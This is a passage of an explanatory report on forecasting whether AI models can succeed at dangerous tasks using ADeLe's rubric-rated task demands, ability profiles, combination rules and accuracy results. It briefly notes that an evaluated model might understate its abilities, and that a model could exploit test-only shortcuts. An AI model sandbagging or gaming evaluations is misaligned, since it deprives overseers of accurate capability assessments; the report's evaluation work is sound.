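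When GPT-4o disagreed strongly with the humans, it overrated the demand. Zhou and colleagues found that it rated none of the 900 questions two or more levels below the consensus. This matters for safety because overrating the demand makes the forecast underestimate the model.

The check is also limited because the raters had helped develop the method, so they probably understood the rubrics better than an outsider would. According to the preprint, some questions were beyond the raters' expertise, and tiredness may have caused some inconsistent scores. Scoring by an independent group that included subject specialists would be a stronger test.

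Raters can also agree and be wrong. Zhou and colleagues state that the levels have no ground truth and that humans are not a gold standard. In their supplement, they discuss questions that GPT-4o answered correctly even though both it and the humans rated them at level 5. One asked which technique an osteopath should use on a patient with back pain. They conclude that either both ratings were wrong or something outside the 18 scales affected the result. The ratings should be judged mainly by whether they help to predict success on new tasks.

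GPT-4o's ratings are at least fairly stable. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the average agreement between the old and new ratings was 0.92. Ratings for everyday knowledge were the least stable, at 0.74, even though reordering the options doesn't change how much knowledge a question requires.

### Rating a dangerous task from its description

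Rubrics are appealing for safety work mainly because the rater does not have to attempt the task, and judging a task is plausibly often easier than doing it. Someone who could not write a string quartet can still see that writing one requires knowledge of harmony.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o disagreed more with the humans on questions it got wrong. The average correlation across the scales was −0.06, and they conclude that there is little or no association. But the correlation was 0.38 for applied sciences, 0.29 for social sciences and 0.27 for natural sciences. With only 50 questions per scale, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an annotator may judge the knowledge a question requires less reliably when it lacks that knowledge.

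The scores also depend on what the description includes. "Repair the gears on this bicycle" requires knowledge of bicycles, but the same request with a complete manual attached requires much less. A dangerous task likewise has a different profile for a user who already has good instructions and equipment than for one who starts with nothing. Evaluators would have to specify what the user has before rating the task, and would probably need to rate several versions.

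Many tasks can be done in more than one way. Under the rubric for verbal expression, raters score the simplest expression that would solve the task, and the same principle makes sense for the other demands. To apply it to a dangerous task, raters must know the easiest way to do the task. A rater who knows only a difficult way will set the demands too high, and the forecast will again underestimate the model.

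A more detailed description would help with both problems and leave the rater less to guess about the steps, but it could also help someone carry out the task. ADeLe provides little evidence on how much detail to include because its questions each have a single checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues also removed the questions that GPT-4o had rated as most ambiguous or subjective. Good agreement on the remaining questions does not show that raters would agree about a project that takes weeks.

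#### When the annotator gives no score

Commercial models may also refuse to rate dangerous tasks. At one stage, Zhou and colleagues discarded 171 of their 18,462 questions (0.9%) because GPT-4o had not returned a usable annotation. OpenAI's moderation filters had blocked some of these questions, and the annotations for others were in the wrong format, but the preprint does not give separate figures for the two causes.

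Losing 0.9% of ordinary questions makes almost no difference to ADeLe, but a moderation filter is most likely to block descriptions of dangerous tasks. The annotator could therefore work on nearly every safe question and still fail on the few tasks that the forecast is for.

Evaluators can avoid the provider's filter and keep the description private by running an open-weight annotator on their own computers. Zhou and colleagues tried two such models. DeepSeek-V3 had an average agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus, close to GPT-4o's 0.86, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 0.74. A model run this way may still refuse because of its training.

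Evaluators could also ask specialists to rate the task. Zhou and colleagues automated the rating because ADeLe needed almost 290,000 scores, but one dangerous task needs only 18. Their human raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on one scale, or about a minute per score, so a specialist could complete a profile in roughly 20 minutes. A complex task would take longer, but even a full day for each of several specialists would cost little compared with the rest of a safety assessment. Using specialists seems better for the most dangerous tasks, with a model's ratings as a cross-check. Specialists may also agree more about what a task requires than about how much AI adds to biological risk, because the question is narrower.

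A rater can only score the demands that the rubrics cover, and a task far above level 5 gets the same 5+ score as a task at level 5.

### Rating the model instead of the task

The OECD published AI capability scales in June 2025. According to the ADeLe Team, which promotes a competing method, the OECD's experts assign levels directly to the models. With ADeLe, raters assign levels only to the tasks, and the models' levels come from their results on those tasks.

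The ADeLe Team reasonably argues that its approach is more robust because test results can show whether a set of scales helps predict performance. If an expert rates a model's reasoning at level 4, an evaluator can't infer from the rating alone how often the model will succeed on a level-4 task. With ADeLe, the evaluator can look up the model's success rate on hundreds of questions at that level and notice if the ratings have stopped matching the results.

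The team also acknowledges that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement its own, especially for policymakers. Expert ratings help summarise the general state of AI, but they don't replace a demand profile for a particular dangerous task.

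## How are the two profiles combined into a forecast?

To turn a demand profile into a forecast, evaluators also need the model's abilities on the same 18 scales and a rule that converts the 18 comparisons of ability with demand into one probability. The same abilities and demands can lead to a forecast of 12% or 82%, depending on the rule.

### From test results to an ability profile

To measure how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B knows, evaluators could plot its success rate against the level of science knowledge each ADeLe question requires. But some questions that require little science are hard for other reasons, such as difficult mathematics, and a failure on one of those is weak evidence about how much science the model knows.

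Questions that demand only science would solve this problem, but hardly any exist. Testing every combination of demands is also impossible, because six levels on 18 scales make about 100 trillion combinations. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions at each level of a scale on which no other demand is higher. The question about the 58-year-old man, for example, has a 4 for natural sciences and a 5 for applied sciences, so they use it to measure applied sciences but not natural sciences.

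For Llama-3.1-405B and natural sciences, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, at levels 2 to 5. Zhou and colleagues calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve, which they call a characteristic curve, to the four points. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability on this scale is 4.3. Repeating the procedure on the other scales gives the ability profile.

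Strictly, a model's ability is defined as the area under its curve from level 0 upwards. If a model always succeeds below level 4.3 and always fails above it, its graph is a rectangle 4.3 wide and 1 high, with an area of 4.3. A sloping curve that crosses 50% at level 4.3 loses some area below that level and gains about as much above it, so its area is still close to 4.3. The area and the 50% point differ more for weak models that often fail even at the lowest levels. For instance, a curve with a slope of 1 that crosses 50% at level 0.5 has an area of 0.97. Using the area also means that ability can't be negative.

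The fit includes one invented point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which gets half of the total weight. Assuming a rate of zero is reasonable because, by the rubrics' rule of thumb, only one person in 10^19 could solve a level-20 task, and far fewer than 10^19 people have ever lived. The point has little effect on a curve that falls steeply within the data. It matters more for the strongest models, which still solve many level-5 questions. Some of their abilities are above 5, where ADeLe has no separate levels, so these values depend partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

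#### What the profile leaves out

A model's ability gives the position of its success curve but not the slope. If two models with an ability of 4.3 face a task at level 5, the one with a slope of 2 has a 20% chance of success, and the one with a slope of 0.5 has a 41% chance. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and for knowing what one knows, and flatter ones for knowledge of the social sciences. An evaluator who has only the ability profile would miss the resulting difference in the chance of success, which is largest for tasks well above or below the model's ability.

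A model's score for one ability can also depend on its other abilities. A question at level 4 for natural sciences may also require level-4 reasoning, because the selection excludes only questions that demand a higher level of another ability. If most of the science questions were like this, a model that knew the science but reasoned badly would get a low science score. Copying existing questions wouldn't change the score, but replacing them with questions that place different demands on other abilities could. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how demands are correlated in ADeLe and that this may make forecasts less well calibrated.

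The main advantage over item response theory is that an ability comes from one model's results alone, so it does not depend on which other models were tested. The drawback is that each model must answer thousands of questions. When Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions whose demands were nearly identical to another question's, the remaining 6,179 produced similar profiles.

Among the 15 models profiled, knowledge depended mostly on model size, whereas models trained to reason at length were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. These models also seemed better at mind modelling, but only about 300 questions measured it. A small reasoning model and a large older one could therefore have similar average scores but fail at different tasks.

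### Adding margins or multiplying chances

The simplest method compares the two profiles and predicts failure if any ability is below the corresponding demand. This is easy to explain and shows which ability is too low. But it treats each ability as a strict limit, so a model that falls short by 0.1 gets the same forecast as one that falls short by 3.

Evaluators can get a probability by first calculating the margin on each scale, which is the ability minus the demand. The logistic function σ then converts a margin into a chance. They still have to decide how to combine several margins, and psychometricians have two standard rules. As *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains, a compensatory model sums the skills, so that one can make up for another, while a non-compensatory model multiplies the probabilities. In simplified form, for three abilities a and three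 demands d:

Adding: P = σ((a₁ − d₁) + (a₂ − d₂) + (a₃ − d₃))

Multiplying: P = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × σ(a₃ − d₃)

For example, a model has abilities of 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and a task has demands of 3, 3 and 4. The margins are +1.5, +1.5 and −1.5. Adding them gives +1.5, so the forecast chance of success is σ(1.5), or 82%. The multiplying rule instead converts each margin to a separate chance (82%, 82% and 18%) and multiplies them, which gives 12%.

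Adding suits tasks that can be done in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. If the picture is blurred, good hearing can make up for it. Multiplying suits tasks that need every ability at once. For example, a driver who can't see the road will fail however well they can steer.

Many dangerous tasks probably combine the two rules. A long project may fail if any stage fails, which favours multiplying across stages. Within a stage, however, a model might look up knowledge it lacks or get it from a knowledgeable user. An evaluator who wrongly multiplies would underestimate the model. If the right rule is unclear, reporting the forecast under both would be sensible.

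Multiplying also works badly with many scales. A model that exceeds all 18 demands by two levels has an 88% chance of success on each scale, but the product is only 10%. The calculation assumes the 18 chances are independent, which they are not. Each characteristic curve already includes failures caused by other demands, so multiplying counts some failures several times.

### Letting data choose the rule

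Evaluators can test the two rules on safe tasks. The most informative items are ones where a model has a large surplus in one ability and a shortage in another. Adding would be the better rule if the model above solved about 80% of the items on which it has those three margins, and multiplying would be better if it solved about 12%. Items that demand similar levels of every ability are less useful because both rules may fit them equally well after some rescaling.

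*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) made this kind of comparison for language models on planning tasks, using statistical models with one to four abilities inferred from the results rather than rated with rubrics. With two abilities, the non-compensatory version predicted left-out results better, giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%, against 70% for the compensatory version. Both versions had 2,178 parameters, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the difference. The compensatory version was hardly better than a statistical model with a single ability. The non-compensatory version's advantage is modest, but it suggests that strength in one planning ability doesn't fully make up for weakness in the other.

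The best rule can vary even within one test. *The Development of a Multidimensional Diagnostic Assessment With Learning Tools* analysed a test of how well people mentally rotate objects. For three of its four modules, a rule that requires every skill scored best on two standard measures of fit. For the remaining module, a rule under which any one skill is enough scored narrowly best on one measure, and a more general model that allows both patterns scored best on the other. A single rule is therefore unlikely to be right for all dangerous tasks.

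*An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Second Language Listening Comprehension* warns that a mismatched rule cannot give an accurate diagnosis of a test-taker's skills. But *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) describes a simulation in which DeMars (2016) generated answers with a non-compensatory rule, fitted both compensatory and non-compensatory models, and found only a small difference in estimation error. Both can be true if the wrong rule does little harm on average but a lot in unusual cases. A forecast for an AI model with a very uneven profile would be one of those cases.

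### A formula between the two rules

Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no fitting beyond the ability profile. It converts the 18 margins into chances, adds the chance of guessing the answer as a nineteenth value, and takes a generalised mean:

S = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₉^r) / 19)^(1/r)

The setting r determines how much a low value pulls the result down. When r is 1, S is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, which here is the nineteenth root of the product of the nineteen values. The table applies these means to the three chances in the example above, leaving out guessing.

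| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Add the margins | 82% |
| Average the chances (r = 1) | 61% |
| Generalised mean with r = 0.25 | 53% |
| Geometric mean of the chances (r = 0) | 50% |
| Multiply the chances | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues tried three settings of r, and 0.25 ranked the items best overall. They reason that the largest shortages are the most informative, so an ordinary average gives them too little weight, while the geometric mean may give them too much.

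However, the percentages themselves are hard to trust. Suppose a task demands level 4 on one scale and nothing on the other 17, and a model has an ability of 1 on that scale and 4.5 on the rest. The model's chance of success on the scale that matters is 5%, but the geometric mean of the 18 chances is 84% because the 17 irrelevant scales raise it.

The guessing term causes the opposite error. A model has almost no chance of succeeding at a dangerous task by guessing, and if that chance is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero for even the most capable model. With r = 0.25 the effect is smaller, but a model with a 90% chance on all 18 scales would get a forecast of only 72%. The formula is useful for ranking tasks and explaining a forecast, but a regulator who needs a probability should use a method fitted to actual results.

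### Fitting an assessor

Logistic regression is the simplest fitted assessor that Zhou and colleagues tried. It uses 19 numbers for each item, the 18 demands and unguessability, and estimates a weight for each number from one model's successes and failures. The logistic function then converts the weighted sum into a probability. How much each demand matters therefore depends on the data, but the rule is still compensatory. A low demand for knowledge can always offset a high demand for reasoning, and an extra level of reasoning lowers the sum by the same amount whatever else the task requires.

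The main assessor is a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3 and then whether the demand for formal-science knowledge is above 2. A program chooses the questions that best separate the model's successes from its failures. If 40 of the items used for fitting fall in one group and the model solved 10 of them, the tree's forecast for a new item in that group is a 25% chance of success.

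A single tree can depend too much on chance patterns in the data. The program therefore fits each tree to a different random sample of the items, considers only some of the 19 numbers at each question, and averages the trees' forecasts.

With a random forest, evaluators don't have to choose between adding and multiplying, because some branches can predict failure whenever one demand is high and others only when two demands are high together. The forest needs enough items with each combination of demands to learn these patterns. For a task harder than any in the data, it can only repeat success rates from the items it was fitted to.

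Zhou and colleagues fit a separate forest for each model from the items' demands and that model's results, without using the ability profile. Comparing abilities with demands explains the idea, but their most accurate forecasts come from the forest. Good forecasts from the forest are therefore evidence that the demand ratings are useful, but weaker evidence that an ability of 4.3 means what it appears to mean.

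To see which of the 19 numbers matter, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the values of one at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Knowing what one knows mattered most, followed by unguessability. The importance of unguessability is a concern for safety work, because it helps on ADeLe partly because some questions are multiple-choice and others are open, and dangerous tasks don't differ in this way. But leaving out unguessability, atypicality and volume made the forecasts only slightly worse.

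For comparison, Zhou and colleagues built two assessors that use a question's text instead of its demands. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained further to predict success. This training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose results it predicted, while training the demand-based forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor. The demand-based forest's inputs are also easier to inspect, since an evaluator can ask a specialist whether a task's rating of 5 for applied sciences is right.

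### Estimating abilities with Bayesian inference

ADeLe's characteristic curves measure one ability at a time. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates several abilities together. Suppose a program fails a task that requires it to remember a hidden reward, understand that the reward still exists and navigate to it. If the program does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

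Researchers begin with a wide range of possible values for each ability. They give more weight to combinations of values that make the observed results more probable. To forecast a new task, they average the forecasts from all the plausible combinations, so the forecast reflects any remaining uncertainty about the abilities.

Burden and colleagues applied this to 68 programs from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs seek rewards in a simulated arena. They estimated navigation and vision from 69 tasks and multiplied the two chances, because navigation doesn't help a program that cannot see the reward. One program succeeded on 54% of the tasks, and its navigation ability was estimated at 2.5, give or take 1.1, on a scale that ends at 5.3. This wide range shows that 69 tasks were too few for a precise estimate. For programs that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of the tasks,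 forecasts on held-out items were still better than forecasts based on the average success rate.

In a second test, one team designed 30 simulated programs and another tried to work out the programs' abilities from their results. The second team described about 75% of the programs correctly. It failed to spot programs that imitated an understanding of hidden objects by using a trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible. An evaluator could overestimate a language model in the same way if the model had a shortcut that worked only on the test questions.

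The method requires specialists to state which abilities a task uses and how those abilities combine. This is a lot of work for a large set of benchmarks, but the combination rule for a dangerous task deserves careful thought anyway.

#### A rule with an adjustable weakest link

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bayesian method to six language models and 19,535 benchmark items. It combines margins with a soft minimum, an average weighted towards the smallest margin. A setting called τ (tau) controls the strength of this weighting. When τ is 0, the rule is a plain average, and as τ grows, the forecast depends more on the smallest margin. If the rule's added constant is zero, the forecast for the earlier example is 62% at τ = 0, 38% at τ = 1, and 18% if only the smallest margin counts.

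To choose τ, they simulated the answers of 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checked how well they could estimate those abilities from the answers. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 at τ = 0 and 0.84 at τ = 1. They chose τ = 1, although τ = 2 gave a slightly higher average, because τ = 1 did best on the ability hardest to estimate. They used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so, as they acknowledge, the test shows that the method works if the rule is right, but whether real tasks follow the rule remains to be tested.

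They also found that one system's results determine the shape of its ability profile but not its height. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as in item response theory, so raising the constant has the same effect as raising all the abilities. To compare heights, they estimated one constant for all six systems, which again makes each system's ability levels depend on which other systems are included. This is a problem when an ability is compared directly with the level a task requires, but not when a forecast uses both the abilities and the constant.

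### Rating importance instead of demand

For workplace tasks, Prunty and colleagues asked employees how important each ability is, not what level of it is required. Employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they picked five abilities and divided 100 points among them. Quality checks left 410 responses from six areas of work. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by these points.

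The points measure how important an ability is to a task, but not how much of that ability the task demands. Answering a simple customer question and drafting a complex contract might both get 70 points for language. If their other points also matched, a system would get the same suitability score for both, although the contract is much harder. Prunty and colleagues say the score is comparative and does not give a probability of success. Applied to a dangerous task, it could indicate which of two models is better suited, but not whether either would succeed.

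Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked highest for all 18 activities, largely because most of them relied on similar abilities, such as planning and language. It stayed first for 17 when Prunty and colleagues varied how far one ability could make up for another. This stability is reassuring for someone choosing between systems, but it is less relevant to a safety forecast, because a change of rule can move a probability from 82% to 12% without changing the ranking.

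Employees may also overlook some of the abilities they use. They seldom chose spatial reasoning or metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), and Prunty and colleagues suspect these abilities are hard to notice in oneself. Specialists who rate a laboratory procedure from memory could make the same mistake, which is a reason to have them go through a rubric for every ability instead of naming the five that come to mind.

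Prunty and colleagues chose importance ratings because it would take an organisation too long to rate the demands of all its work. They expect that rating demands directly would allow calibrated predictions of success.

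## How accurate are the forecasts on ordinary questions kept out of the fitting?

Zhou and colleagues tested their forecasts on 15 language models and the 16,108 questions in ADeLe, which cover 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. The demand-based forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new questions of familiar types. On benchmarks left entirely out of the fitting, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and it was about 0.70 for models trained to reason at length.

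### The main results

Six of the models were OpenAI's, ranging from the small Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. Five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers. The researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand and found that 98 were right.

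For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues fitted the three assessors described above, based on demands, word embeddings and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In the test on random items, they split the questions into ten parts and forecast each part with assessors fitted on the other nine. In the two stricter tests, they held out whole tasks or whole benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC from their preprint, with the calibration error in brackets. These averages give stronger models more weight, but an unweighted average would be almost the same.

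| Held out | Demands | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On random items, the fine-tuned Llama ranks questions as well as the demands do, and slightly better for ten of the 15 models. On held-out benchmarks, where the questions are of a new kind, the demands rank them better for all 15 models, and their calibration error is less than a third as large. This is probably because the fine-tuned Llama learned features of particular benchmarks, such as their wording, that predict success only on those benchmarks.

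Word embeddings did worse than guessing on held-out benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. Cross-validation alone can produce such a result. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate on the remaining questions, and leaving out an easy one lowers it. An assessor that can only rely on this average will therefore forecast too high for the hard benchmark and too low for the easy one. This effect may also have slightly lowered the other two assessors' scores.

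### How strict are the tests?

The result on random items is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 99% of the questions in a benchmark on date arithmetic and 27% of those in a chemistry benchmark. An assessor that only recognised which benchmark a question came from could therefore rank questions fairly well. Suppose a model solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size. Forecasting each benchmark's average for all its questions gives an AUROC of 0.81, even though the forecasts are identical within each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues compare their assessors with a single average for all questions, which always scores 0.5. An average for each benchmark would have been a tougher comparison.

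Holding out a whole benchmark removes this shortcut, since the assessor has no results from it. But the 20 benchmarks come from only nine papers, and some are very similar. For example, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA are all meant to test reasoning about the timing of events, so when researchers hold out TimeQA, the assessor can still learn from the other two. A dangerous task may have no such close match among the safe ones, so 0.75 could be optimistic even as a guide to other text questions. Holding out every benchmark from one paper, or every question from one field, would imitate the real problem better.

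The low calibration error is calculated across many benchmarks at once, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If an assessor forecasts 50% for every question in two equally large benchmarks and the model solves 30% of one and 70% of the other, the combined calibration error is zero, even though the forecast for each benchmark is off by 20 percentage points. An evaluator with a single dangerous task has the same problem, because an average error of 0.04 doesn't bound the error for one task.

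### Why are reasoning models harder to forecast?

The fall from random items to held-out benchmarks is very uneven across models. The table gives the demand-based AUROC for five of them.

| Model | Questions solved | Random items | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
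| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The last three are reasoning models. Average AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.70 across all six reasoning models in the test, and from 0.82 to 0.77 across the other nine. On held-out benchmarks, forecasts based on the demands rank o1's successes and failures hardly better than the fine-tuned Llama does (0.710 against 0.704), though they are much better calibrated. This is a problem for forecasts about frontier models, which now usually reason at length before they answer.

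Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why forecasts get worse on new benchmarks. First, with only 63 tasks, many combinations of demands are rare or missing, and some benchmarks, such as the chemistry one, have demand profiles that hardly overlap with the rest. Second, ADeLe has very few extremely hard questions, so the best models seldom fail for lack of ability. The researchers suggest that questions covering the whole range of demands could bring accuracy on new benchmarks up to the level for random items, but the paper doesn't test this. One simple test would be to remove some of the existing tasks and see how quickly accuracy on held-out benchmarks falls. If it falls steeply when only a few tasks are removed, adding more tasks would probably help.

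The shortage of hard questions can't fully explain the drop in AUROC. The 7B DeepSeek model failed 44% of the questions, so its assessor had plenty of failures to learn from, yet its AUROC fell about as much as o1's. GPT-4o failed far fewer questions, but its AUROC fell less than half as much.

More plausibly, the assessor was fitted on too few questions that are easy in one respect and hard in another. Small reasoning models tend to reason well but know little, and an assessor can learn to forecast such a model only from questions with that combination of demands.

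Two further results in the supplement fit this account. When Zhou and colleagues tested the simpler, compensatory logistic regression on held-out benchmarks, it scored within about 0.02 of the random forest for every model that doesn't reason at length, but only 0.61 for o1. How demands combine therefore seems to matter more for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues also fitted one assessor to the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input. It had 15 times as much data but no new questions, and it did slightly worse on held-out benchmarks (0.735). If the gaps are in the questions, results from more models would not fill them.

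Reasoning models may also fail for reasons the rubrics don't cover. If so, more questions of the same sort would not be enough. The published results don't show whether they do.

### How many of the scales are needed?

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with fewer inputs. They also tried replacing the demands with a single input, GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average AUROC for each version.

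| Inputs to the random forest | Random items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The six most important dimensions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
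| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 11 broader dimensions merge related scales, such as the three for metacognition, by taking the highest level among them. The six most important dimensions are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of the formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. With these six, the forest ranks questions from new benchmarks nearly as well as with all 19 inputs, although its calibration error rises from 0.04 to 0.06. For o1, the ranking improves from 0.71 to 0.74. With 19 inputs and only 20 benchmarks, the forest probably learns some patterns that don't carry over to new benchmarks.

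It would still be a mistake to drop the other scales. Zhou and colleagues chose the six by their importance on these same questions, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. The choice also depends on the models, since knowledge of the natural sciences is the fourth most important input for the DeepSeek models but isn't among the top ten for the OpenAI or Llama models. Because the six leave it out, a forecast based on them would not directly account for how much biology or chemistry a task requires.

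Forecasts that use only atypicality, volume and unguessability score 0.74 on random items, which means that much of a model's success on common benchmarks can be predicted without rating the knowledge or reasoning involved. These forecasts are much less accurate in new settings, scoring only 0.64 on held-out benchmarks and 0.60 for o1. Zhou and colleagues removed the three inputs together, so the separate contributions of volume and atypicality are unclear. When inputs were shuffled one at a time, volume ranked eighth of the 19 and atypicality tenth, well behind unguessability.

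#### A single difficulty rating comes close

The last row of the table is the most awkward for the rubric method. On random items the full set of inputs beats the single difficulty rating by 0.11, but on held-out benchmarks the advantage shrinks to 0.05. For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single rating actually gave the better ranking. (The captions of the two supplementary tables for held-out tasks and benchmarks appear to be swapped, but the average for the single rating is 0.70 in both.)

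Zhou and colleagues' claim that the rubrics exceed the alternatives by a large margin is fair for random items. For ranking questions from a new benchmark, which is closer to the safety problem, asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty seems to give most of the accuracy. Forecasts based on the rubrics' demands are still clearly better calibrated, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09, and the demands can show why a model is likely to fail, which a single difficulty rating cannot. An evaluator could easily compute both forecasts and look into any task on which they disagree.

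The results don't depend on using GPT-4o as the annotator. AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.74 with demand ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.71 with ratings from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Switching to an open-weight annotator would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for ordinary questions.

### Models and questions outside the test

The strongest model tested, o1, dates from December 2024 and is at least two generations old. Newer models would presumably solve more of ADeLe, leaving fewer failures for an assessor to learn from. While o1 failed about 2,500 of the questions, a model that solved 97% would fail fewer than 500, and some of those failures would be due to wrong answer keys. Forecasts for current frontier models need harder questions, and scales with levels above 5 to describe them.

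The questions were also unusually clean. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 and removed 27% of them, mostly because GPT-4o had flagged the question or its answer key as poor, or because the two graders did not agree on a clear verdict on GPT-4o's answer. They left out benchmarks that require long answers or allow several valid ones. These choices are sensible for a first test, since a forecast can't be scored without a reliable result, but they mean that the reported accuracy applies to short text questions with one checkable answer. None of the 63 tasks has a model act over many steps with tools, so this test doesn't show whether the forecasts hold for agents.

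Zhou and colleagues argue that their figures understate what the method can do. Some of the grades and demand ratings are wrong, and many models answer the same question differently on different runs, so no assessor could reach an AUROC of 1. This is true, but all three tests contain the same noise, so it can't explain why AUROC falls from 0.84 on random items to 0.75 on held-out benchmarks.

All of these results come from the team that designed the rubrics. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a favourable post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is not independent either, because its writer is a secondary author of the paper and acknowledges probably being biased. A much stronger check would be for another team to forecast how current models will perform on benchmarks created after the rubrics, and to record those forecasts before running the models.

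### Can people or the models themselves do better?

Human intuition is a weak baseline for comparison. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. They also cite work showing that people's predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

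A model's own view of its chances might be more useful, since the model could draw on information that isn't in the question. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and translation. After answering a question, each model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven points, including its confidence, how much effort the question had taken and how able it was to answer it.

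Of the seven ratings, effort or ability was usually the best predictor of a model's success, and confidence seldom was. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. On a subset of the tasks, the ability rating reached an AUROC of 0.89 for both GPT-5.2 mini and Claude. Nearly all the models were also overconfident, while their effort ratings tracked their actual success more closely. Earlier researchers had concluded that external assessors predict a model's success better than its own confidence does, but confidence may have been the wrong rating to ask for.

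But the 0.89 is not comparable with ADeLe's 0.75, because the questions and models differ and Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected these ratings after the model had answered. After attempting a problem, a model has evidence about its success that no forecast made beforehand could use. Collecting such ratings for a dangerous task would require the model to attempt it.

In one experiment, models could decline hard questions, and in some conditions they first had to consider their likely effort, ability or confidence. Claude got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32% of the questions it chose to answer right, and 42% when it first considered all three factors. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 38%, 44% and 53%. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved, staying between 52% and 53%, because it rarely declined the questions it would get wrong.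 Its advance ratings contained some useful information, but it did not act on them. These advance judgements are informative but far from reliable, since Claude still got more than half of its chosen questions wrong after considering all three factors.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that success is easier to predict on tasks that mainly require recalling facts than on tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and that harder reasoning tasks were less predictable than easier ones. The demand-based forecasts were least accurate for reasoning models. Both methods are therefore less accurate when tasks involve long chains of reasoning, as many dangerous tasks would.

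Self-assessment could still be used to check a demand-based forecast. It needs no rubric or fitted assessor, and in principle a model could rate its chances from a description of the task alone. But the model being evaluated might refuse to answer or understate what it can do.

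## Do the forecasts hold for agents on long tasks?

Unlike ADeLe's questions, most dangerous tasks would take many steps. A model would attempt them as an agent, using a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Researchers have started to forecast agents' success, mostly on coding tasks. Their forecasts predict success on new tasks of a familiar kind clearly better than an agent's average score does. But the forecasts lack most of the accuracy they could have on benchmarks that were left out of the fitting, and nobody has shown that the predicted probabilities there match how often agents succeed.

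### Forecasts for coding agents

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) uses four benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, an agent gets a software project and a problem report, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent does tasks in a command-line terminal. In GSO, it must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

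They use the Rasch model, but split the agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

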